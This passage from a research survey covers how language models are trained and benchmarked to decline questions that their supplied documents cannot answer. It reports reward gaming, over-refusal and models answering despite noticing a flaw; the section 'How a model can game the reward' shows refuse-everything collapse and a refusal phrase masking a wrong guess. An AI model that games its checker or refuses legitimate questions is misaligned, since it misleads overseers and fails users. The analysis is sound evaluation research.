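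When the evidence was insufficient, the strict mode declined 98% of the time and the relaxed mode 94%. Lin and colleagues don't report a rate of false refusals for either mode, but the averaging rule makes some likely. If one table cell contains the whole answer and scores 1, while the other two fragments score 0.05, the average is 0.37 and the strict mode declines. The rule could also accept a question the fragments can't answer. The small model learned from labels that gave 0.5 to partly relevant fragments, so three fragments that are on topic but lack the answer could average 0.5 and pass.

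The control token can be adjusted in a similar way. The best version from Lu and colleagues always takes the more probable token, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Without retraining, a developer could instead have the model decline whenever the probability of "unanswerable" exceeds 0.3, or only when it exceeds 0.8. Lu and colleagues tested only one threshold, so it's unclear whether the generator version also beats the classifier version at others.

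### Choosing an operating point

The right level of caution depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions and on how much each kind of error costs. Let u be the share of questions that are unanswerable, f the rate of false refusals and m the rate at which the model answers unanswerable questions. If a false refusal costs c_F and an invented answer costs c_I, the average cost per question is

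$$C = (1-u)\,f\,c_F + u\,m\,c_I$$

Suppose the ferry company could choose between Lu and colleagues' classifier version (f = 27.9%, m = 5.4%) and their best generator version (f = 7.9%, m = 7.8%). A false refusal costs it 1 unit, perhaps a short phone call, and an invented answer costs 10. Treating every reply that isn't a refusal as an answer, 1,000 questions would give:

| Unanswerable share | Version | False refusals | Invented answers | Total cost |
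|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Classifier | 251 | 5.4 | 305 |
| 10% | Generator | 71 | 7.8 | 149 |
| 50% | Classifier | 140 | 27 | 410 |
| 50% | Generator | 40 | 39 | 430 |

The generator version does much less harm overall if a tenth of the questions are unanswerable, but the classifier version does slightly less if half are. When half are unanswerable, the classifier version is better if an invented answer is more than about 8.4 times as harmful as a false refusal. When a tenth are, an invented answer would have to be about 76 times as harmful. If the two errors are equally harmful and fewer than about 8% of questions are unanswerable, a chatbot that never refuses would do less harm than either version, although it would invent an answer to every unanswerable question.

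For a single question with probability p of being unanswerable, declining is cheaper when p·c_I is greater than (1 − p)·c_F, or

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_I}$$

If an invented answer is 10 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is 0.09. But p, the probability that a question is unanswerable, has to reflect how often passengers ask unanswerable questions. A model trained on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions may give the dog question a p of 0.5. If only a tenth of passengers' questions are unanswerable, the company should multiply the model's odds by 1/9, which lowers p to 0.1. This is just above the threshold, so the chatbot should decline. If an invented answer were only five times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold would be 0.17 and the chatbot should answer.

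The consequences of a mistake also differ between questions. A passenger who believes an invented dog policy may be turned away at the dock, while a wrong answer about the colour of the ferry does no harm. A company that can sort questions by topic would do better with a low refusal threshold for travel rules and a higher one for trivia than with one threshold for everything.

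## Preference and reward training for refusals

A threshold chosen after training can only act on the probabilities a model already computes. Developers can also make the training itself reflect how serious each error is. After the imitation stage, they usually train the model further, either on pairs of better and worse replies or on a score for each reply. Both methods can penalise an invented answer directly.

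### Learning from a better and a worse reply

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a context x (the conversation and its source), a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. *Stable-RAG* (2026), which applies the method to retrieved passages, gives the standard loss, which for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

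Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a copy of the model frozen before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The setting β controls how sharply the loss changes with π.

Suppose the frozen copy of the ferry chatbot gives an honest refusal about dogs a log-probability of −20 and an invented answer −10. Before DPO training, the chatbot is identical to its frozen copy, so both probability ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training moves the refusal to −15 and the invented answer to −25, their log-ratios become 5 and −15, a difference of 20. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.13.

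With a single bad reply, InfoNCE has the same form as DPO: the negative log of σ applied to the difference between two scores. InfoNCE computes the scores from embeddings, whereas DPO computes them from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in each reply, relative to those assigned by the frozen copy. DPO therefore acts directly on what the model will write.

DPO shares a weakness with InfoNCE because its loss depends only on the difference between the replies' scores. If the refusal had dropped to −22 and the invention to −32, the loss would still be 0.13, although the refusal would be about seven times less likely than before. The lost probability has to go to other replies, some of which may be new inventions. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) reports that rejected replies dominate the loss, so DPO often fails to make the preferred replies more probable.

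The choice of pairs also matters. FaithDial's bad replies never included needless refusals, but developers can add them. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) includes both needless refusals and made-up tool calls in its rejected replies for models that call software tools.

### Trust-Align

In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) did the same for models that must answer from supplied documents. They paired questions with different mixes of relevant and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 combinations. For unanswerable questions, they chose documents that resembled the right ones but didn't contain the answer, so that a model couldn't learn to refuse just by detecting off-topic documents.

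Song and colleagues took the rejected replies in their preference data from a model's real mistakes. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, ran it on all the combinations and found about 41,000 faulty replies, including 13,067 answers to unanswerable questions and 8,786 refusals of answerable ones. They kept roughly the worst half and paired each with a preferred reply, which was either a fixed refusal or an answer with citations that GPT-4 had assembled from reference claims. The final set has 19,000 pairs.

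Their main refusal score combines both kinds of error, but the number of each kind can be calculated from that score and the share of questions answered. The table gives these numbers for LLaMA-3-8B on ASQA, which has 610 answerable and 338 unanswerable questions. A question counts as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer.

| Version of LLaMA-3-8B | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused |
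|---|---|---|
| Prompted with two examples | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| FRONT, a rival training method | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 19.8% | 51.2% |
| Trust-Align (DPO) | 31.8% | 64.8% |

The first two versions barely distinguish the questions. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes similar extremes in small models. When told to refuse if the context was insufficient, they often refused even when it contained good evidence. Without that instruction, they almost always answered.

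Trust-Align is far better than either extreme, but most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. DPO then raised correct refusals by 13.6 points and false refusals by 12.0, which looks more like a lower threshold for refusing than better recognition of unanswerable questions. With the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B, DPO lowered both rates, false refusals from 21.1% to 11.0% and correct refusals from 51.5% to 42.3%. Across nine models and three datasets, DPO gave a higher combined refusal score than fine-tuning alone in 17 of 27 cases, and it improved citations more consistently.

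False refusals can be much more common on other questions. On ELI5, whose questions need longer explanations, the 8-billion-parameter Trust-Align model refused 64.7% of answerable questions and 89.7% of unanswerable ones, by the same counts. That fits the DeclineCraft result described earlier, in which a Trust-Align model attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions.

Unanswerable examples are necessary in training. When Song and colleagues removed them all, the model answered every question. Leaving out the preference pairs aimed at refusal errors lowered another model's refusal score on ASQA by 2.8 points, only slightly more than the 2.2 points it lost when the pairs about citations were left out.

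### A score with three values

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies instead of prepared pairs of better and worse replies. A checker scores each reply, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The result depends heavily on how the checker scores refusals.

A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − λ(1 − p). This is above zero, the score for refusing, only when

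$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| Penalty λ | Answer only if p exceeds | Expected score for answering at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than a refusal. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason models still invent answers after training. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

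Suppose two chatbots can each correctly answer 60 of 100 passengers' questions. The first declines the remaining 40, and the second guesses and gets four right. The first scores 60 whatever the penalty for wrong answers. The second scores 64 with no penalty, 28 if each wrong answer loses one point (λ = 1), and −44 if it loses three (λ = 3). A developer who picks models by the score without a penalty will keep picking the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the problem, because this scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds no clear answer.

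They propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question so that one model can adapt to any threshold. They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula makes it 3. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of λ = 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8, to score retrieval products that are not told about the penalty.

Training with a fixed penalty λ gives the model one level of caution. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) addresses this by training a separate model for each penalty, which takes a lot of compute. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a model whose confidence target can be adjusted without an external decision system.

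If the checker compares answers only with a reference, a model tied to a knowledge source gets +1 for a right answer from memory, even when its documents don't contain that answer. The reward then trains the model to answer correctly rather than to stay faithful to its documents.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the scheme with λ = 1. For each question, the model writes a group of replies. A reply's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

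Suppose the ferry chatbot writes two refusals and two invented policies about dogs. If the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, all four replies get −1. Since none differs from the average, the model learns nothing from them. The three-valued reward gives the refusals 0 and the invented policies −1, so the average is −0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives the refusals an advantage of +1 and the invented policies −1.

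A refusal scores above the group's average exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Wei and colleagues say that any group with a correct answer discourages refusal, but a group with one correct answer and two wrong ones would still encourage it.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, and tested it on unseen questions from the same set:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
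|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| DPO, one round | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| DPO, three rounds with fresh pairs | 57.5% | 29.5% | 13.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-valued reward produced half as many wrong answers as the two-valued one, but correct answers fell by 3.7 points. That is a very good tradeoff for most purposes. DPO didn't help much unless it used new preference pairs from the updated model, and a fourth round made the results worse again, with 33.9% wrong answers.

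The trade-off was worse on MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions that the model hadn't been trained on. Compared with the two-valued version, wrong answers fell from 73.7% to 15.9%, but correct answers also fell from 26.1% to 15.0%, a loss of over two fifths. Wei and colleagues don't label which questions the retrieved documents answer, so the rate of false refusals in the strict sense isn't available for either dataset.

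They also varied the reward for refusing while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. This is equivalent to changing λ. For example, subtracting 0.5 from rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, then doubling the results, gives 1, 0 and −3. The advantage formula cancels out both the subtraction and the doubling.

| Reward for refusing | Equivalent λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
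|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model responded to the reward much as the theory predicts. Raising λ from 1 to 3 increased refusals by 9.7 points and reduced correct answers by 6.1 points, so roughly 63% of the answers it gave up would have been right. That share should fall between 50% and 75%, because this change in λ raises the confidence threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.75.

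Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but their score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which assumes λ = 1. If a wrong answer counts three times as much as a correct one, the most cautious version scores 3.1 and the neutral one −1.6, so a ferry company would probably want the cautious version. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar control over the trade-off in other models, and finds that moderate rewards for refusing reduce accuracy only slightly, particularly in larger models.

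### How a model can game the reward

The simplest way for a model to avoid a penalty is to refuse every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model checker with a simple rule-based one, the trained model refused 96.4% of questions and got essentially none right, probably because the rule rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. If a checker accepts only half of all correct answers, an answer with a 90% chance of being right has a 45% chance of earning the reward. At λ = 1, refusing is then the better choice. Once a model refuses everything, every reply in a group gets the same reward, so the model can't learn to start answering again.

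*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this collapse in search agents. For each question, it sets the reward for refusing at one minus the estimated chance of success, then subtracts a penalty that varies by batch to discourage excessive refusal.

A refusal followed by a guess is harder to catch. Suppose a checker gives +1 whenever the right answer appears, 0 if it doesn't but the reply contains a refusal phrase, and −λ otherwise. At λ = 1, a chatbot with a 20% chance of guessing the dog policy correctly would average −0.6 by guessing outright and 0 by declining. It would average +0.2 by replying "The notice doesn't mention dogs, but they travel free", because the opening phrase cancels the penalty for a wrong guess. Naik and colleagues' rule of scoring a reply by its worst claim would remove this advantage.

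Rewards can also train a model to do more than refuse with a stock phrase. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for refusing and then correctly naming the missing information. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model handles unanswerable questions about as well as much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, while largely keeping its performance on answerable ones. *GRACE* (2026) is closer to the ferry chatbot's situation because it rewards a model for recognizing whether the supplied evidence is sufficient and for basing its answer on that evidence. It outperformed the methods it was compared with, but its training requires the key evidence to be marked for every question, and the results come from single runs on small models.

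Training on human preferences does not by itself stop a model from inventing answers. A reward model trained on ratings like those in Nahar and colleagues' experiment would encourage invention. In the TruthRL comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a prediction of what people prefer, left the refusal rate on CRAG almost unchanged at 7.6%.

### SALU and RUL

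Two papers from 2025 apply RLHF to refusals in conversational search. *Harnessing RLHF for Robust Unanswerability Recognition and Trustworthy Response Generation in LLMs* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents SALU, which fine-tunes a model on answers and a fixed refusal phrase, then rewards confident refusals of unanswerable questions and penalises confident made-up answers. The hallucination rate on unanswerable questions reportedly fell from 8.9% before the reward stage to 1.3% after it. *Contextual Candor* (Robinson and Rivera, 2025) presents RUL, which adds an answerability classifier and rewards refusals that give a reason and a next step. RUL reportedly refuses 92.0% of unanswerable questions, and raters gave its refusals 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness.

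Neither set of figures is safe to rely on, because neither paper reports the size of its dataset, the number of annotators or exactly which language model it trained. SALU describes its model only as "e.g., LLaMA-2 or Baichuan", and RUL names two quite different training algorithms as examples without specifying which it used.

The baseline results are a more serious problem. SALU's dataset is Chinese and RUL's extends an English one, yet both papers report the same accuracies for a BERT classifier: 0.752 for sentences, 0.891 for paragraphs and 0.829 for ranked lists. The same three numbers appear in Lajewska and Balog's results on their own dataset, but there 0.891 and 0.829 are both accuracies for ranked lists, from different ways of combining scores. Their accuracies for single passages were only 0.634 and 0.589. Three experiments on different data are very unlikely to agree to three decimals,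 and neither new paper explains the match, so the improvements over these baselines can't count as evidence.

SALU's tables also conflict. In one, a model fine-tuned only to answer detects 71.0% of unanswerable questions, while in another it hallucinates on 88.7% of them. SALU's reward model, as the paper defines it, receives the conversation, the question and the reply but not the retrieved passages, so it cannot check whether a refusal is justified. RUL's reward model does receive the context, and rewarding informative refusals is a good aim, but the method needs to be tested with documented data.

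### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models can fail to decline unanswerable questions even though they write out a long chain of working before they reply. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five of these models 1,000 mathematics problems with flaws such as a deleted condition, and prompted them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models often invented the missing detail or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

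The models' reasoning often contained the right conclusion. Liu and colleagues interrupted it at intervals and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles, it could correctly refuse at one of these points. Most models could also explain why the problem was unanswerable when asked, though that request reveals that something is wrong. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations provide better evidence. They separated answerable from unanswerable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, mostly reaching over 80% by the end.

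This resembles what Slobodkin and colleagues found for questions about passages. Liu and colleagues found that the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability in the failed cases than in the successful ones, so the signal was present but too weak to stop the reasoning. Training on a binary reward may produce this pattern, because it rewards a model for finishing with an answer despite any signs during its reasoning that the question is unanswerable.

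Their remedy uses software to monitor the model's activations during reasoning for signs that the problem is unanswerable. When the software finds them, it intervenes to encourage a refusal, without changing the model's weights. The table shows results before and after the intervention for three of the models.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | Answerable problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
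| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Unlike the DPO stage of Trust-Align, this greatly increased correct refusals while barely reducing performance on answerable problems. With the intervention, however, Qwen3-14B declined 78.2% of the flawed problems but correctly explained the flaw in only 69.0%. The problems also differ from the ferry passenger's question about her dog, because they lack a condition in the problem itself. A monitor for the ferry chatbot would have to detect that a separate document lacks a fact, possibly when the model has learned a plausible answer in training.

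## How well current models recognise unanswerable questions

Models tested since January 2025 have declined anywhere from none to about four fifths of unanswerable questions. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models. Much of the rest comes from differences in the tests' instructions, the passages supplied and the definition of a refusal.

### Nine models on MTRAG

The MTRAG results give the fullest breakdown, although they date from January 2025 and the models are old. Katsis and colleagues told nine models to decline with a fixed sentence if the documents did not contain the answer. The grades in the table are conditioned scores from judge models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is an estimate of false refusals, based on the share of unanswerable questions each model declined and its answerability accuracy on a subset of 426 questions, which should include all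 55 unanswerable ones.

| Replies from | Grade, answerable | Grade, partly answerable | Unanswerable questions declined | Other questions refused (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.88 | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.47 | 44% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.62 | 34% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.47 | 33% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.71 | 20% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.66 | 20% | 3% |
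| Command-R+ | 0.74 | 0.63 | 13% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 7% | 1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0% | 1% |

No model declined even half of the unanswerable questions, although these came with no passages. Katsis and colleagues say that the two smaller Llama models do comparatively well only because they answer "I don't know" too often. This criticism fits the 8B model, which refused 33% of unanswerable questions and about 23% of the others. The 70B model distinguishes the two kinds of question to some extent, and GPT-4o-mini does so better than either Llama model.

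The models did worse when unanswerable questions came with passages. In one setting, Katsis and colleagues kept the relevant passages for each question and added search results to bring the total to five passages. A program that never refused would correctly decide whether to answer on 371 of the 426 questions, an accuracy of 0.87, and none of the nine models beat that. Each model therefore made about as many false refusals as correct ones, or more. Failed searches can't explain the false refusals, because the models were given the relevant passages for the answerable questions.

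### MTRAG-UN a year later

Rosenthal and colleagues published MTRAG-UN in February 2026 with 666 tasks, 28% of them unanswerable or partly answerable, compared with 15% in MTRAG. Most of the 13 models they tested still did worse on unanswerable questions. DeepSeek-V3 and the two GPT-OSS models did better on them because they often replied that they didn't know. Rosenthal and colleagues call this a stark improvement on the earlier results.

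It probably is an improvement, but they don't report how often these models refused questions the passages did answer. As with the smaller Llama models, frequent refusals can come from a general tendency to refuse. Part of the change may also reflect the choice of models, since DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024 and is no newer than the MTRAG results, but Katsis and colleagues hadn't tested it. The prompt also newly asked models to request more information when a question is underspecified, which could make them more willing to withhold an answer.

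Of the models, GPT-OSS-120B had the best average grade across all kinds of question, with 0.76 when given the right passages and 0.65 when given search results. The human-written replies got 0.96 and 0.92.

### Rankings in the SemEval competition

In the 2026 competition built on these benchmarks, the ensemble from Bondarenko and colleagues came first of 26 teams on the track for writing replies from reference passages. It scored 0.7827, compared with 0.6390 for the best baseline, GPT-OSS-120B. Since the ensemble's software declined every question with an empty source, this result hardly tests whether models can recognise unanswerable questions.

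Three of the ensemble's seven models also responded individually to the 97 unanswerable questions. Each model's prompt included a worked example in which the user's question came with no documents and the reply declined to answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined 79.4% of the questions, and Meno-Lite-0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model, declined 54%. Qwen2.5-32B declined only 23.7% and often fabricated answers to the rest.

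The paper's ranking of single models should be read with care for the same reason. GLM-4.6 leads with 0.75, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scores 0.71. But Bondarenko and colleagues never ran GLM-4.6 on the 97 unanswerable questions, and its average is so high that it must include full marks for them, presumably from the fixed reply. With full marks on the same questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku would score about 0.76.

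Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026), in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, describe a system with the opposite problem. It ranked 2nd of 38 in retrieval, but in generation it ranked 23rd of 26 with reference passages and 20th of 29 with its own search results. They attribute the low generation ranks mainly to not modelling unanswerable questions. Their prompt told GPT-4.1 to answer the last question using the documents and didn't mention declining. This problem couldn't affect the retrieval rank because that track scored only answerable questions (*Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, 2026).

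The arithmetic supports their explanation. The 97 unanswerable questions made up 23% of the 429 scored on the reference-passage track. If the system declined none of them, full marks on all 97 would have raised its score from 0.51 to about 0.75, not far below the winner's. It could have identified these questions by checking whether the source was empty. On the track with search results, it would have needed to judge whether the passages contained the answer.

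Lupart and colleagues also argue that their system generally avoids inventing information when the collection lacks an answer, because its faithfulness scores stay fairly high on those questions. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a reply can be faithful to the source and still mislead, like the bicycle rule offered to the passenger with a dog. They acknowledge that the system doesn't always tell users what information is missing.

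A stronger model doesn't guarantee a better score. In *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Elchafei, Emam and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write replies from search results and scored 0.3241, while Lupart and colleagues scored 0.4865 with GPT-4.1. H-RAG's search was weaker, and the paper doesn't break the score down by answerability, so it is unclear how much refusals affected the result. The prompt may also have lowered the score, because it told GPT-5 to avoid explicit references to "the context", and it is hard to write an honest refusal without mentioning the documents.

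### Altering passages that models could use

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids the empty-source shortcut by starting with questions that models can answer from a supplied passage, then altering the wording so that the passage no longer supports a definite answer. It has 176 ways of doing this, covering six kinds of uncertainty at three levels of intensity. In the ferry notice, for example, one could delete the line about bicycles or add a line that contradicts it. Because software generates the items, researchers can produce new ones when models have memorised the old.

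One part of the benchmark uses short-answer questions from Natural Questions, and the other has 1,506 items that require several documents. For the short-answer part, the researchers drew 100 base questions from those that every frontier model in the study had answered correctly before any alteration. A model that fails after the alteration therefore probably understood the question, but it may still have known the answer from training, which makes the test harder than it would be with a company's private documents.

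Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 model variants, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and first published the results in October 2025. Even frontier models fell below 50% refusal accuracy on multi-document tasks. Some models answered from passages that no longer supported an answer, and others refused when they should have answered.

*RefusalBench* prompts models for either an answer or a specific refusal code, and its short-answer test counts a refusal as correct only if the code matches the reason the passage fails. A model that declined because information was missing, when the passage actually contradicted itself, would get no credit. The figure below 50% therefore doesn't mean that models answered more than half of the altered questions. This scoring is reasonable for a system that has to explain its refusals, but much stricter than MTRAG's. Some items are also doubtful,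 since the human pass rate, apparently the share that reviewers accepted as sound, was 93.1% for the short-answer test and 88.3% for the multi-document one.

### Search agents

A search agent decides what to look up and when to stop. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that need several steps and have a flaw at one of them. The flaw is a false premise, a missing detail or a fact nobody knows. For example, "Where was the linguist who invented the lightbulb born?" would have a false premise at the first step. The rest of the question is sensible, so an agent may carry on and report Edison's birthplace.

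Each model answered once without search and once with up to eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A refusal counted only if it gave the right reason. Asking for the missing detail or correcting the premise also counted. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | Correct refusals, no search | Correct refusals, with search | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
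| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1% | 15.6% | 32.5% | 51.2% |

Nine of the ten models correctly refused less often when they could search. Xie and colleagues conclude that search turns a correct refusal into a failure more often than the reverse. For several models, though, the main cause of the drop seems to be the limit of eight searches. Excluding runs that ended without a reply, Qwen3.6-27B refused correctly 36% of the time with search and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 32%, about the same as without it. This comparison is rough, because the excluded runs may have involved harder questions. Running out of searches is also usually less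 harmful than inventing an answer. GPT-5.4, by contrast, almost never ran out of searches and answered nearly three quarters of the flawed questions.

Every model's rate of correct refusals depended on the position of the flaw. GPT-5.4 correctly refused 38.5% of questions when the flaw came at the last step, 16.7% when it came at the first and 7.8% when it came in the middle. The rate also varied with the kind of flaw, ranging across the ten models from 17.1% to 59.0% for false premises, 11.0% to 27.4% for unknown facts and 1.2% to 11.6% for missing details. A search can find a sentence that contradicts a false premise, but it cannot find a detail the user left out, such as which ferry they meant.

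When the models declined, they gave the right reason 84.7% to 98.4% of the time. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that the main difficulty is committing to a refusal rather than working out why one is needed. This figure alone doesn't establish that, because the models that answered may not have noticed anything wrong. Better evidence comes from runs in which the search results exposed the flaw in the question. In 42.4% of these, GLM-5.1 searched further and then answered as if the question were sound.

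These scores are probably lower than a company would see from the same models in a well-designed chatbot, because Xie and colleagues gave the models no instruction to decline and switched off their thinking modes. The test questions are also flawed whatever documents the agent reads, whereas the passenger's question about her dog is a sound one that the notice doesn't answer. All 889 questions call for something other than a direct answer, so the test can't detect false refusals.

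### Reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (June 2025) is the main source for the claim that training models to reason makes them worse at declining to answer. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets, which include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective answers or outdated information. Reasoning training reduced the models' ability to abstain by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. A carefully written system prompt helped in practice, but the researchers don't think it fixes the underlying problem.

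The result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models often recognised internally that a problem was unsolvable and then answered it. MTRAG-UN offers weak evidence of the same effect. When given the right passages, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, got an average grade of 0.54, compared with 0.61 for DeepSeek-V3. That average covers every kind of question, so the gap may have little to do with refusals. AbstentionBench mixes questions with and without an accompanying text, so its 24% isn't an estimate for a model that answers from documents. The figure also describes models from mid-2025, and developers may have changed their training since.

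### Questions with no source

Some tests of refusal supply no documents and measure whether a model declines questions it cannot answer correctly from memory. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* proposes a Refusal Index for this, defined as the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A model with a high index refuses mainly the questions it would have missed. Those questions differ from model to model, whereas a question that a supplied document doesn't answer is unanswerable from that document for every model. A model could therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

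In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) ran both kinds of test on 26 and 27 September 2026 to compare GPT-6 Sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with Jev, a fast model that only chooses among preset options. One test had 1,373 medical examination questions and no source. For 162 of the questions, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", and GPT-6 Sol picked it for 8.6% of those. It got 94.6% of the questions with a real answer right.

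GPT-6 Sol scored only 8.6%, but it had no warning that some questions were unanswerable. In an earlier study that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, such warnings raised GPT-4o's score on the same questions from 3.7% to between 44.4% and 51.8%. The options also included "None of the above", which is a sensible reply to the test's 100 questions about organs that don't exist. Jev chose it for 38 of them. GPT-6 Sol's low score therefore doesn't mean that it invented an answer to every other question. Switching off GPT-6 Sol's reasoning lowered its score to 4.3%, or 7 questions instead of 14. This small difference doesn't contradict the AbstentionBench result, because that result is about training and not how much a finished model reasons before it replies.

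The other test is closer to answering from a source. The model read a research abstract without its conclusions and answered the study's question with "yes", "no" or "maybe". The instructions defined "maybe" as inconclusive or mixed evidence. GPT-6 Sol chose "maybe" for only 25.5% of the 55 inconclusive abstracts. This suggests that a recent model still leans towards a definite answer when the text doesn't support one, but the evidence isn't strong because judging whether findings are inconclusive is partly a matter of opinion. GPT-6 Sol's overall accuracy of 78.2% was almost the same as a single human annotator's (78.0%).

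GPT-6 Sol is the newest model in any of these tests. None of the tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026, so it is still unknown how well those models decline questions that the supplied documents don't answer.

### Why the scores disagree

| Test | Does the prompt ask for refusals? | What comes with an unanswerable question | What counts as success |
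|---|---|---|---|
| MTRAG | Yes, with a set phrase | Nothing, or search results | Any refusal |
| RefusalBench | Yes, with a code | Altered passages | A refusal with the right code |
| HopRefusalBench | No | Whatever the agent finds | A refusal for the right reason |
| Medical examination | No, but it is one of the options | Nothing | Choosing that option |

Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Bondarenko and colleagues revised a prompt to encourage the model to give the most helpful answer possible and to share partial information instead of declining. The score on 96 validation questions fell from 0.757 to 0.648, mainly because the model stopped declining unanswerable ones.

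Scores from different tests are hard to compare. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best models at declining in MTRAG-UN, while the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 17.0% in HopRefusalBench. These results don't show that DeepSeek's models got worse, because the tests differed. MTRAG-UN used a prompt that asked for refusals, and it accepted any wording. HopRefusalBench had no such prompt, required the right reason for declining, and counted nearly half of the runs as failures because they ran out of searches.

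The share of unanswerable questions in a test can reverse the ranking of chatbots' scores, just as it did with the ferry company's costs. Suppose one chatbot declines 60% of unanswerable questions and wrongly refuses 10% of answerable ones, while a second never refuses anything. The table shows how often each would correctly answer or decline, given the mix of questions in three of the tests.

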